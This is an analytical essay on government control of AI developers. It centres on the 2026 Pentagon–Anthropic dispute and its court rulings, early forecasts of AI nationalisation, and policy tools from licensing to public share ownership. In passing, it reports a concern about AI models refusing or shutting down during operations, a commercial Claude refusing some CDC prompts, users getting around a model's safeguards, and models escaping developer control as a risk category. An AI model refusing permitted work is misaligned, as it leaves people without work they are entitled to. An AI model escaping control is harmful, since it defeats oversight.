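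Anthropic's policy for these customers allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which had recently begun calling itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

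Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company was also concerned that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wanted the company to trust the department to stay within lawful uses.

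The restrictions were weaker than the argument over them might suggest. They were promises in a contract that Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to keep, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on Pentagon systems. It couldn't see what users asked Claude, or change or switch off a model after delivering it.

Michael still saw a threat to military control. In a later declaration, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. An unnamed Anthropic executive had also asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a particular operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. A commander could reasonably dislike having to call a supplier during a war, but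 Anthropic had suggested the calls as a way to relax a prohibition. Without them, the two uses would have remained off limits.

### Threats and penalties

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

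Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments such as the Pentagon would have up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also ordered that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

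Within hours, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended access to Anthropic's models, and the Treasury and State Department began cutting ties with the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

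Hegseth's order on contractors was the most severe part because it used the state's power over the whole economy to punish a seller. It forbade thousands of other companies to buy the product, even for work unrelated to defence. A government that is dissatisfied with a product can simply stop buying it, as any other customer would.

The Pentagon did not consistently treat Anthropic as dangerous. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model. News reports that month indicated that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was already using the model.

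### Two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. They produced opposite results.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law on sensitive military information systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the measures temporarily | 8 April: the judges refused to suspend the designation |
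| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| What prompted the designation, in the court's view | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal to permit two uses |

In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and punished it without a fair hearing. She also found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect, which left only their claim that they could not trust the company.

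The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. It pointed out that Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without penalty, and that the measures came only after he rejected the contract terms. Michael's memorandum of 2 March gives some support to both sides. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin had good reason to conclude that criticism mattered, but it is harder to tell from Michael's words whether it mattered more than the refusal.

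In its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the appeals court in Washington described Anthropic's rejection of the two uses as what prompted the designation. The court weighed a limited financial loss to one company against judicial interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

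In September the majority held that the designation was reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This seems to conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic can't shut down a deployed model, but Katsas may have meant a different danger. A model trained to decline certain requests will keep declining them after delivery, without further action by the developer. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, which should reveal many such refusals, but probably not all.

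Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but not how often it has let similar rulings stand.

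### After the rulings

The rulings leave Anthropic shut out of Pentagon procurement but not the rest of the economy. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors, and the Washington decision did not revive either. After Lin's ruling, Michael insisted that the company was still a designated risk for the department and its defence contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

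Even Lin never required the military to keep using Claude. By September officials were preparing to move all classified AI work to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products in early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정 2026), a Korean article that cites the BBC. The removal took longer than planned because Claude was part of several systems, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, the successor to the project that Google's employees had protested.

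Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir had good reason to reassure its customer, and a delay of more than a month suggests the change took some effort. Still, the Pentagon found substitutes. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic in February, and the military expanded its work with Google and xAI. Smaller companies also benefited. In April, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that defence AI start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and investors.

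These events support Leung's forecast that companies would face more pressure to serve national defence and that some would sell willingly. They also give some support to the view that private ownership would matter. Anthropic refused the American military two uses of its product, kept refusing after the President threatened it, and still completed its record share sale in November. Lin's injunction had limited the damage by then, so nobody knows how Anthropic would have fared under the full penalties.

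### What a company can refuse

An American company can normally decline to sell to the military, and neither side in the Anthropic case disputed this. They disagreed about selling with conditions. In Washington, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

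This is a fair objection to a supplier that changes its terms once the customer depends on it. But Anthropic's two limits had been there from the start, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company. Thayer's argument therefore justifies replacing Anthropic, but does little to justify a ban on trade between Anthropic and the Pentagon's other suppliers.

Competition limits what any one refusal can achieve. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article in The Cairo Review, predicts that the state will harden its position once a model becomes strategically indispensable. In 2026 the government took a hard line with Anthropic even though Hegseth believed he had many other suppliers, and those alternatives may have made the company easier to punish. If one company had a long lead over the rest, the Pentagon would find it harder to drop that company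 and might prefer to compel it to cooperate.

A company that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its ability to refuse military use. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited such use, but in 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one for intelligence work. Chinese companies have less legal room to refuse their own government, because a 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work.

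### What employees can refuse

Employees have fewer options than their company. They can ask for a transfer, organise a protest or resign, but American employers can generally dismiss someone who won't do the assigned work. Employees don't own the model, so the company can keep supplying it after they leave. Their influence depends on persuading managers that losing them would hurt the company more than losing the contract. Google's managers faced that choice in 2018 over a $9 million contract that they hoped would lead to larger revenue. The same number of resignations would matter less to managers if the contracts were already worth billions.

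In 2026 employees mostly helped a company that had already refused. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief for Anthropic in the Washington case while both employers were expanding their military business. In San Francisco, 38 people working in the field told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. These briefs may have helped persuade Lin, who cited the argument about debate, but they did not stop OpenAI or Google from selling to the Pentagon.

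AI workers are still organising, as their July 2026 letter on pacing automated research shows. Several of their bosses supported that letter, but bosses usually don't support requests to drop a profitable defence contract.

Some researchers gained the power to refuse by starting their own company. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, which let them set the terms for using their models. Very few researchers can raise the money to do the same, and those who do must satisfy investors and customers.

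## Did early writers expect governments to take AI over?

A company can refuse its government only while the government leaves it in control of its own product. Several people who wrote about advanced AI before 2023 doubted that this would last, but they disagreed about what would happen. The state might nationalise a developer or build a rival project with public money. It might instead leave the owners in place and increase its control through contracts, rules and security requirements, as *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) describes. Or companies might keep their lead regardless of what officials did.

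Most of these writers were thinking about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. Many also took seriously the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to design their own successors and progress speeds up sharply. A government has much stronger reasons to step in if that can happen than if AI keeps improving the way other software does.

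### Confiscation

*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013), an essay for a small research group called the Foundational Research Institute, made the bluntest forecast. Tomasik thought the armed forces of powerful countries would have to be very naive to let private AI research run indefinitely. He expected the US military to take the project away from Google or Facebook at some point, unless the military was already ahead in secret. The version on the discussion site LessWrong named Goldman Sachs instead of Facebook, at a time when it was not yet obvious which industry would build advanced AI.

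Tomasik's evidence was that the American government had made technical breakthroughs when it really tried, as with the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the computer network that preceded the internet. He allowed for exceptions if an intelligence explosion arrived before anyone saw it coming, or if the developers hid or moved to a country where nobody could seize their work. He added that governments would ultimately control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google". This alternative weakens the forecast considerably, because an ordinary contract would fulfil it as well as a confiscation would. Google has since sold AI to the Pentagon while keeping full ownership of its laboratories.

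In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost everyone thought superintelligence was remote. If prestigious scientists came to believe that it might well be close, he argued, the major agencies would probably start to monitor the people involved. Any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". Governments that took the risk seriously might also regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. Carrigan (2023) quotes the passage at length in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*.

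Carrigan calls this politically naive, especially the assumption that technology companies stood outside the national security establishment. He has a point, since the Pentagon had paid for much of the early research. But he also treats the whole passage as an expectation, while Bostrom used "probably" only for the monitoring. On nationalisation, Bostrom made the much weaker claim that governments could do it.

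Bostrom expected AI projects to be fairly hard to monitor. He wrote that research needed only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and paper, though an agency could identify most of the capable people with a serious interest in general AI. The best models are now trained in data centres that draw as much power as a city, so a leading project is easier to find than he supposed.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

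Other writers thought a state might build the technology itself. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, discussed a dispute over whether regulation could slow AI. Sceptics argued that competition between countries would defeat such regulation, and some cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman asked how far the nuclear comparison held.

Two years later he and Stuart Armstrong developed the idea, suggesting that a state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced systems, and then start an intelligence explosion (Shulman and Armstrong 2011). A small lead could grow quickly once progress accelerated. If a country is six months ahead and its AI makes research go 20 times as fast, it makes the equivalent of ten years of progress at the old rate before its rival's AI can do the same. Shulman and Armstrong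 thought a gap like that might let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, which no single generation of ordinary military technology would.

They noted that the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Gaps of several years were normal, even though the Soviet Union had spied on the American project and Britain had taken part in it. From this they inferred that states would have strong incentives to advance AI research and to control any system that could start an intelligence explosion.

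That argument is about motives and leaves out the companies. The first reader to comment on their summary asked whether a corporate arms race should also be considered.

The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Tomasik quotes, had asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether the armed forces would try to prevent the creation of very advanced AI because of the danger. The consensus was that they would not, since stopping it at home would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. The same fear could make a government hesitate to take over its own companies, if officials thought the upheaval would slow the companies down.

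Sam Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that once governments became serious about superhuman AI, they were "likely to out-resource any private company". Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March 2015, when Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. He co-founded OpenAI nine months later. He made the remark in passing, in a proposal for regulation under which companies would periodically show officials what their systems could do without revealing how.

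### Control that leaves the owners in place

Leung made the most detailed forecast of the period, and it was deliberately conservative. She expected the pattern from her three historical cases to continue, in which the American state had repeatedly constrained companies and researchers. She distrusted claims that AI would upend politics in unprecedented ways or that AI companies were too big to regulate.

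Her reasoning ran roughly as follows. The state had never built up its own capacity for AI research to match the companies', so it would depend on them for the technology. As rivalry with China grew, officials would increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and use their legal powers to stop technology, knowledge and skilled people from reaching adversaries. She expected export controls in particular, because the government had relied on them in all three earlier cases. Restrictions on researchers might follow, through visas, through export rules on sharing knowledge with foreigners, or through official review of papers before publication. (She also thought researchers' own political influence would shrink.)

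There were signs of this by 2019. Congress strengthened the government's power to block foreign investment in American technology companies in August 2018. That November the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling exports of "emerging technologies", and its list of AI technologies ranged from neural networks to AI chips. Leung did not expect such controls to work very well on software, given the history of encryption controls, and she warned of a backlash from companies and scientists.

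In *AI Policy Levers* (2021), Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Leung, Dafoe and several co-authors reviewed the tools the American government could use under existing law. They thought the government was most likely to use research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls for national security purposes, and much less likely to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President direct private industry. None of these tools takes a company away from its owners.

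In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016, revised 2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence would arrive this century and asked what good policy would then look like. They suggested that it might be better to develop AI in a way that gave "some actor" a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if coordination was about to fail catastrophically. The actor might do this by centralising control of a dangerous technology, or by setting up a monitoring system to catch anyone about to misuse it. The paper did not say that the actor had to be a government, or that any government was likely to take on that role.

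### Companies in front

Zaidi and Dafoe expected the private sector to keep advancing AI "irrespective of what governments do". Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum's 2020 survey of AGI projects had suggested the same.

This forecast and Leung's could both be right, though they seem opposed. A government can stop a company from selling chips to China and still leave it free to train a better model every few months. The two forecasts conflict only over whether the state could stop the research altogether if it wanted to, and Leung did not predict that it would try. Dafoe knew her argument well, having examined her thesis and worked with her on the review of policy tools.

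### What people wanted

Writers who expected a takeover did not necessarily want one. Shulman and Armstrong worried that a national monopoly on advanced AI could become permanent and even totalitarian. Tomasik feared such misuse too, and also that governments would botch the work by failing to see the risks. But he thought a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers, who might be unable to compromise.

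An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good, gives a sense of opinion at the end of the period. Its figures for government and company spending suggest that it dates from the early 2020s, possibly just after 2022. In *Should we nationalize AI development?*, a newcomer proposed that the United States ban private companies from working on sufficiently large models and hire their staff into a new agency. The newcomer argued that merging the companies would remove the need to cut corners on safety to beat domestic rivals, and had never heard anyone suggest the idea.

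A more experienced participant replied that the idea was old and plausible in the long run, but had serious drawbacks for safety. The federal government spent about $6 trillion a year and Alphabet about $0.2 trillion, so a public project could speed AI up. Nations might also race more viciously than companies, and even turn to violence. He said the government knew and cared less about extreme risks from AI than the leading developers did, and guessed that most people worried about such risks would not want nationalisation yet. The newcomer answered that staff hired from the companies would bring their concerns with them to a government agency.

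His first objection relies on the same fact as Altman's forecast, that a determined state can outspend any company. This is something of a problem for anyone who wanted a government takeover to slow AI development.

### Reasons to expect a takeover, and reasons not to

The military stakes are the best reason to expect a government takeover of AI. If a few months' lead could decide the balance of power, it is hard to imagine a government leaving that to a board of directors. The state also has enormous power over a company in its territory. Data centres can't be moved quickly, the company's staff need visas or passports, and the government can send police to its offices.

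The nuclear precedent is less helpful than these writers assumed. When the Manhattan Project began, there was no bomb industry to confiscate. The Army bought its uranium and hired contractors. That history supports the forecasts of a rival government project much better than it supports Tomasik's confiscation scenario. The American railways are a closer precedent for the takeover of a working industry. The government took control of them in December 1917 and returned them in March 1920.

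The cost of nationalising a leading AI laboratory was a modest obstacle at first, when hardly any officials had heard of one, but it has become a large one. In 2014 Google reportedly paid a little over $500 million for DeepMind, which any rich country could have afforded. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised more than 100 times as much, for only part of the company. American law generally requires the government to pay for what it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

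A government that seized an AI company could still lose the researchers who make it valuable. They can resign, and many of the best are foreigners who might find it hard to get a security clearance. Altman wrote in 2015 that the American government had "broken all trust with the tech community", and thought regulation would need a new agency for that reason. The Manhattan Project could recruit scientists who feared a German bomb. To recruit AI researchers, a government would need a similarly persuasive threat or very high salaries.

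A nationalised Google would still want to sell to Europe and India, but their governments might be reluctant to run hospitals and tax offices on software owned by the American state. A company could use that reluctance to resist nationalisation, by spreading its staff and data centres across several countries before any one of them acted. Tomasik doubted that a safe haven would last, because other states might close it down as they do havens for terrorists. That comparison seems strained for a business with customers all over the world.

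### Notice and speed

Beneath these arguments, the forecasts depended mostly on two things: how early governments would notice, and how suddenly AI would improve.

Officials can be slow to notice a technology and then act on it very quickly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August about a nuclear arms race, and little came of it. After Hiroshima, a committee drafted a plan for international control between January and March 1946, and by June the United States had put a version before the United Nations. An idea that would normally have looked extreme became official policy within ten months of the first bombing, although by then the administration had largely stopped believing in it.

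No single event drew political attention to AI as Hiroshima had to nuclear weapons. Neural networks had their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, but by Leung's account Congress did not hold its first hearing devoted entirely to AI until 30 November 2016, when the technology was already widely used in phones.

A very abrupt explosion inside one company could be over before the government understood it, which was the first of Tomasik's exceptions. But if officials could see an explosion coming, they would have strong reason to seize control beforehand. If progress is gradual, governments have plenty of time to notice but no obvious moment to act, and taking over the technology becomes more disruptive each year as banks, hospitals and armies adopt it. Gradual progress therefore favours the kind of control Leung described.

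Most of these writers thought there was time to prepare. Altman put superhuman AI decades away. Bostrom and colleagues cited surveys in which AI researchers thought human-level machines more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, and superintelligence likely within another 30 years. With decades to prepare, a government might have built up its own laboratories, as Altman seems to have assumed. But by July 2026 the leading companies were saying that they could be close to automating AI research.

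A friend warned Tomasik that publicly discussing an AI arms race might alert governments and start one sooner. Tomasik decided the risk was small, because films had already made powerful AI familiar and governments that thought about it early would be less likely to panic. His friend's worry looks a little more plausible now. Aschenbrenner's *IV. The Project* (2024) repeated Bostrom's argument that governments would step in once leading scientists agreed, though *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputed it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recounts that a commission advising Congress formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for general AI.

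### How the forecasts have fared

None of the forecasts came with a date, which makes most of them hard to fail.

| | What the writer expected | What it depended on | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Armstrong | States have strong reasons to control the most advanced AI, perhaps through their own project | A fast intelligence explosion that states see coming | No public sign of a state project that rivals the leading companies |
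| Tomasik | The US military confiscates a leading project, or the government partners with its owner | The military recognises the threat in time | Partnerships, but no confiscation |
| Bostrom's book | Agencies probably monitor developers, and governments could nationalise one | Prestigious scientists think superintelligence is close | Governments test leading models, but have nationalised no leading developer |
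| Altman | Governments outspend any company | Governments become serious | Companies spend far more |
| Leung | The American state tightens its control, notably through export controls | Rivalry with China and a maturing technology | Chip controls since 2022, with some reversals |
| Zaidi and Dafoe | Companies keep advancing AI whatever governments do | Nothing stated | Companies lead, but no major power has tried to stop them |

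Leung's forecast is the easiest to judge because it named an actor, a tool and a direction, and it has been the most accurate. The chip restrictions that began in October 2022 fit it closely. She was also right to doubt controls on software, since the government made only one attempt to license model weights and withdrew it within months. The 2018 list had included chips alongside many kinds of software, and chips turned out to be the easiest for the government to control.

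Less evidence supports her forecast about researchers. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain links to their country's military from entering the United States, but compulsory review of AI papers has not followed. Control has not grown steadily either, since the chip rules were later loosened.

Altman's forecast can be checked against spending figures. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share of American GDP that would be roughly $125 billion a year today. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned almost six times as much capital spending for 2026. Even if only half of that went to AI, it would be nearly three times the Manhattan Project figure. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year and could still outspend any of these companies, but it would have to commit a much larger share of GDP than it did in 1944.

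Zaidi and Dafoe were right that companies would stay ahead. Their bolder claim, that governments could not halt the research, remains untested because no major government has tried. The closest case was the US government's campaign against Anthropic in 2026, but the government wanted the military to use more AI, and its other AI suppliers carried on as before.

In that dispute, Hegseth also openly threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take control of a leading developer's product. The 2021 review had described that law as one of the less likely tools. He was asking for different terms of use and did not try to change the company's ownership.

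## How could a government take control of AI companies, and who wants it to?

A government can control a company without owning it. American officials already influence AI developers as customers and regulators, and they have stronger powers for emergencies. The closer they come to ownership, the more they need permission from Congress. Buying a leading developer outright would also cost far more than developing the atomic bomb did.

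### Contracts and security rules

The US government owns no part of most big arms makers, but it controls them more tightly than almost any other private business. Bostrom (2025) describes how in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. The government is the companies' main customer, so it has great influence over what they make. It decides which employees may see classified information, restricts what they may tell foreigners, and posts its own staff in the factories to check the work. A government committee can also block foreign investors or limit their voting rights.

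Much of this control works because the companies need the government's business. Lockheed Martin makes nearly three-quarters of its sales to the US government, but Anthropic could easily afford to lose its Pentagon contract. Officials also have wide freedom as buyers to choose suppliers and set terms, but the law bars them from punishing a company for what it says. That was one of Judge Lin's reasons for blocking most of the measures against Anthropic.

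Officials would probably need a new law to make every large developer vet its researchers and guard its model weights to a military standard. Security rules in a contract bind only the contractor, and export controls, though they apply to every company, mainly cover what leaves the country or reaches a foreign national.

### Power to block a model

No federal law requires a licence to train or release an AI model. Congress could create one under its power to regulate interstate commerce, as it did for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. A president acting alone has much less power to require one. According to The Cairo Review, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process in which developers give the government early access to new models for classified testing. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect this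 access, even though the order calls it voluntary.

The government has already restricted one model, Fable 5, without a settled procedure. Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Officials came to believe, reportedly after a warning from Amazon's cloud business, that users could get around its safeguards, and they temporarily restricted access. Anthropic thought the problem was limited. The government gave no specifics, and it was unclear which official had the authority to decide. A developer may well obey such an order even if it could win in court, because it needs the government's help with things like chips and electricity.

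Anthropic had asked for the government to have clearer powers. In June 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared his framework to aircraft regulation because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI had published a proposal eight days before Amodei's that did not give the evaluator the power to block a release.

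In October, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company said it represented the June framework, but the draft made blocking a model fairly difficult. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, give the main steps:

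1. An independent evaluator registers with the Commerce Department and examines the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind must report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. If the department wants to stop the model, it asks a federal court for an order and makes its own detailed case.
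4. The judge decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and must consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

The threshold was also high. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes it as an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

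Hashim thinks the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Unlike that bill, the draft would not license evaluators or set standards for them, so evaluators might compete to offer the easiest audits. It would also stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm that leaving a model available could cause.

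Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, since the executive branch had spent months trying to punish it. But a judge could check abuse by reviewing an order within days after it took effect, which would keep a dangerous model off the market in the meantime. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the bill's wording on state laws.

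The next month, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would leave ownership of the companies unchanged. It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government involvement in the overall pace of development. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

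The most unusual element is the speed limit, which would make a developer wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which it says could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Because the wait restricts research use but not sales, it would burden a developer less than a pause. But it would be hard to enforce, since an inspector would have to distinguish engineers using the new model for ordinary programming from those using it to design its successor.

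Some critics don't want Amodei to design the rules at all. Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and that the industry should not regulate itself. A self-interested company can still propose a good rule, but the draft bill that leaked a month later gave Karpf's suspicion some support.

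### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the President require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them before its other orders. The President can also allocate scarce materials, subsidise production and demand information from industry. The company's ownership doesn't change, and it is paid for the orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a priority order can be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for a year.

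President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and share safety-test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Act much more forcefully, by making Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions.

It is doubtful whether the Act allows that. A priority order normally puts the government ahead of other customers for something a company already sells. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to accept every lawful request would be a new product. The government could have replied that it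 wanted the same model under a different contract, and that the President can have the regulations changed. Hegseth used the supply-chain designation instead, so no court had to rule on these arguments.

The power to require priority orders also excludes employment contracts, so the President can't use it to make researchers stay. This limit would matter more for an AI developer than for a factory, because retraining a model takes skilled people who are willing to do it well.

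### Shares for the public

A government that owns shares can vote on a company's decisions and collect part of its profits. The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank. In August 2025 the administration acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely by converting $8.9 billion of promised grants into shares. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained a financial interest but little formal control.

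The leading AI developers had no comparable grants to convert. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake as a gift. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes CNBC's estimate that the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of the company in March. Sam Altman had first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025. In June 2026 Trump spoke of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies and said Americans would become very rich.

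Divided among about 342 million people, the offered stake comes to only roughly $125 each, and the annual dividend would be a small fraction of that. Trump would need Congress to approve the payments, because the Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, suspects that companies would be paying to avoid attacks by the administration. After the campaign against Anthropic, a developer might reasonably question whether such a gift was voluntary.

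Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take a much larger stake, with voting rights. His bill of 18 June 2026 (summarised in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*) would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). A seven-member commission, nominated by the President from bipartisan lists and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest.

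Under Sanders's plan, the government would pay nothing for the shares. The People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, tried to correct some critics who thought he wanted to spend public money on them. If a company with 100 shares paid by issuing new ones, it would have to give the fund another 100, and each existing owner's stake would fall by half.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders gave two main reasons. He argued that the public should share the wealth because developers trained their models on the work of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. He also argued that a handful of billionaires should not decide the future of such a powerful technology. The first is a decent argument for sharing the money, but an ordinary tax on profits could do that too, so the case for giving the government votes in the companies has to rest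 on the second.

The two aims also conflict. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion, and that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. That dividend comes to $350 billion a year. A company pays the same dividend on every share, so the companies would have to distribute about $700 billion for the fund to receive that much. If they couldn't, the fund could sell shares, but it would then lose votes that Sanders wants it to have.

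Investors would challenge the tax in court. The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes other than income taxes among the states by population, and a tax on owning shares might count as direct. Thomson Reuters describes the bill as taxing systemically important AI activity. That framing could help the tax survive, because a tax on an activity only has to be uniform across the country. Investors could also argue that taking half a company is a seizure without compensation, even if Congress calls it a tax. The bill has little chance under the present Republican Congress, so courts are unlikely to hear these arguments soon.

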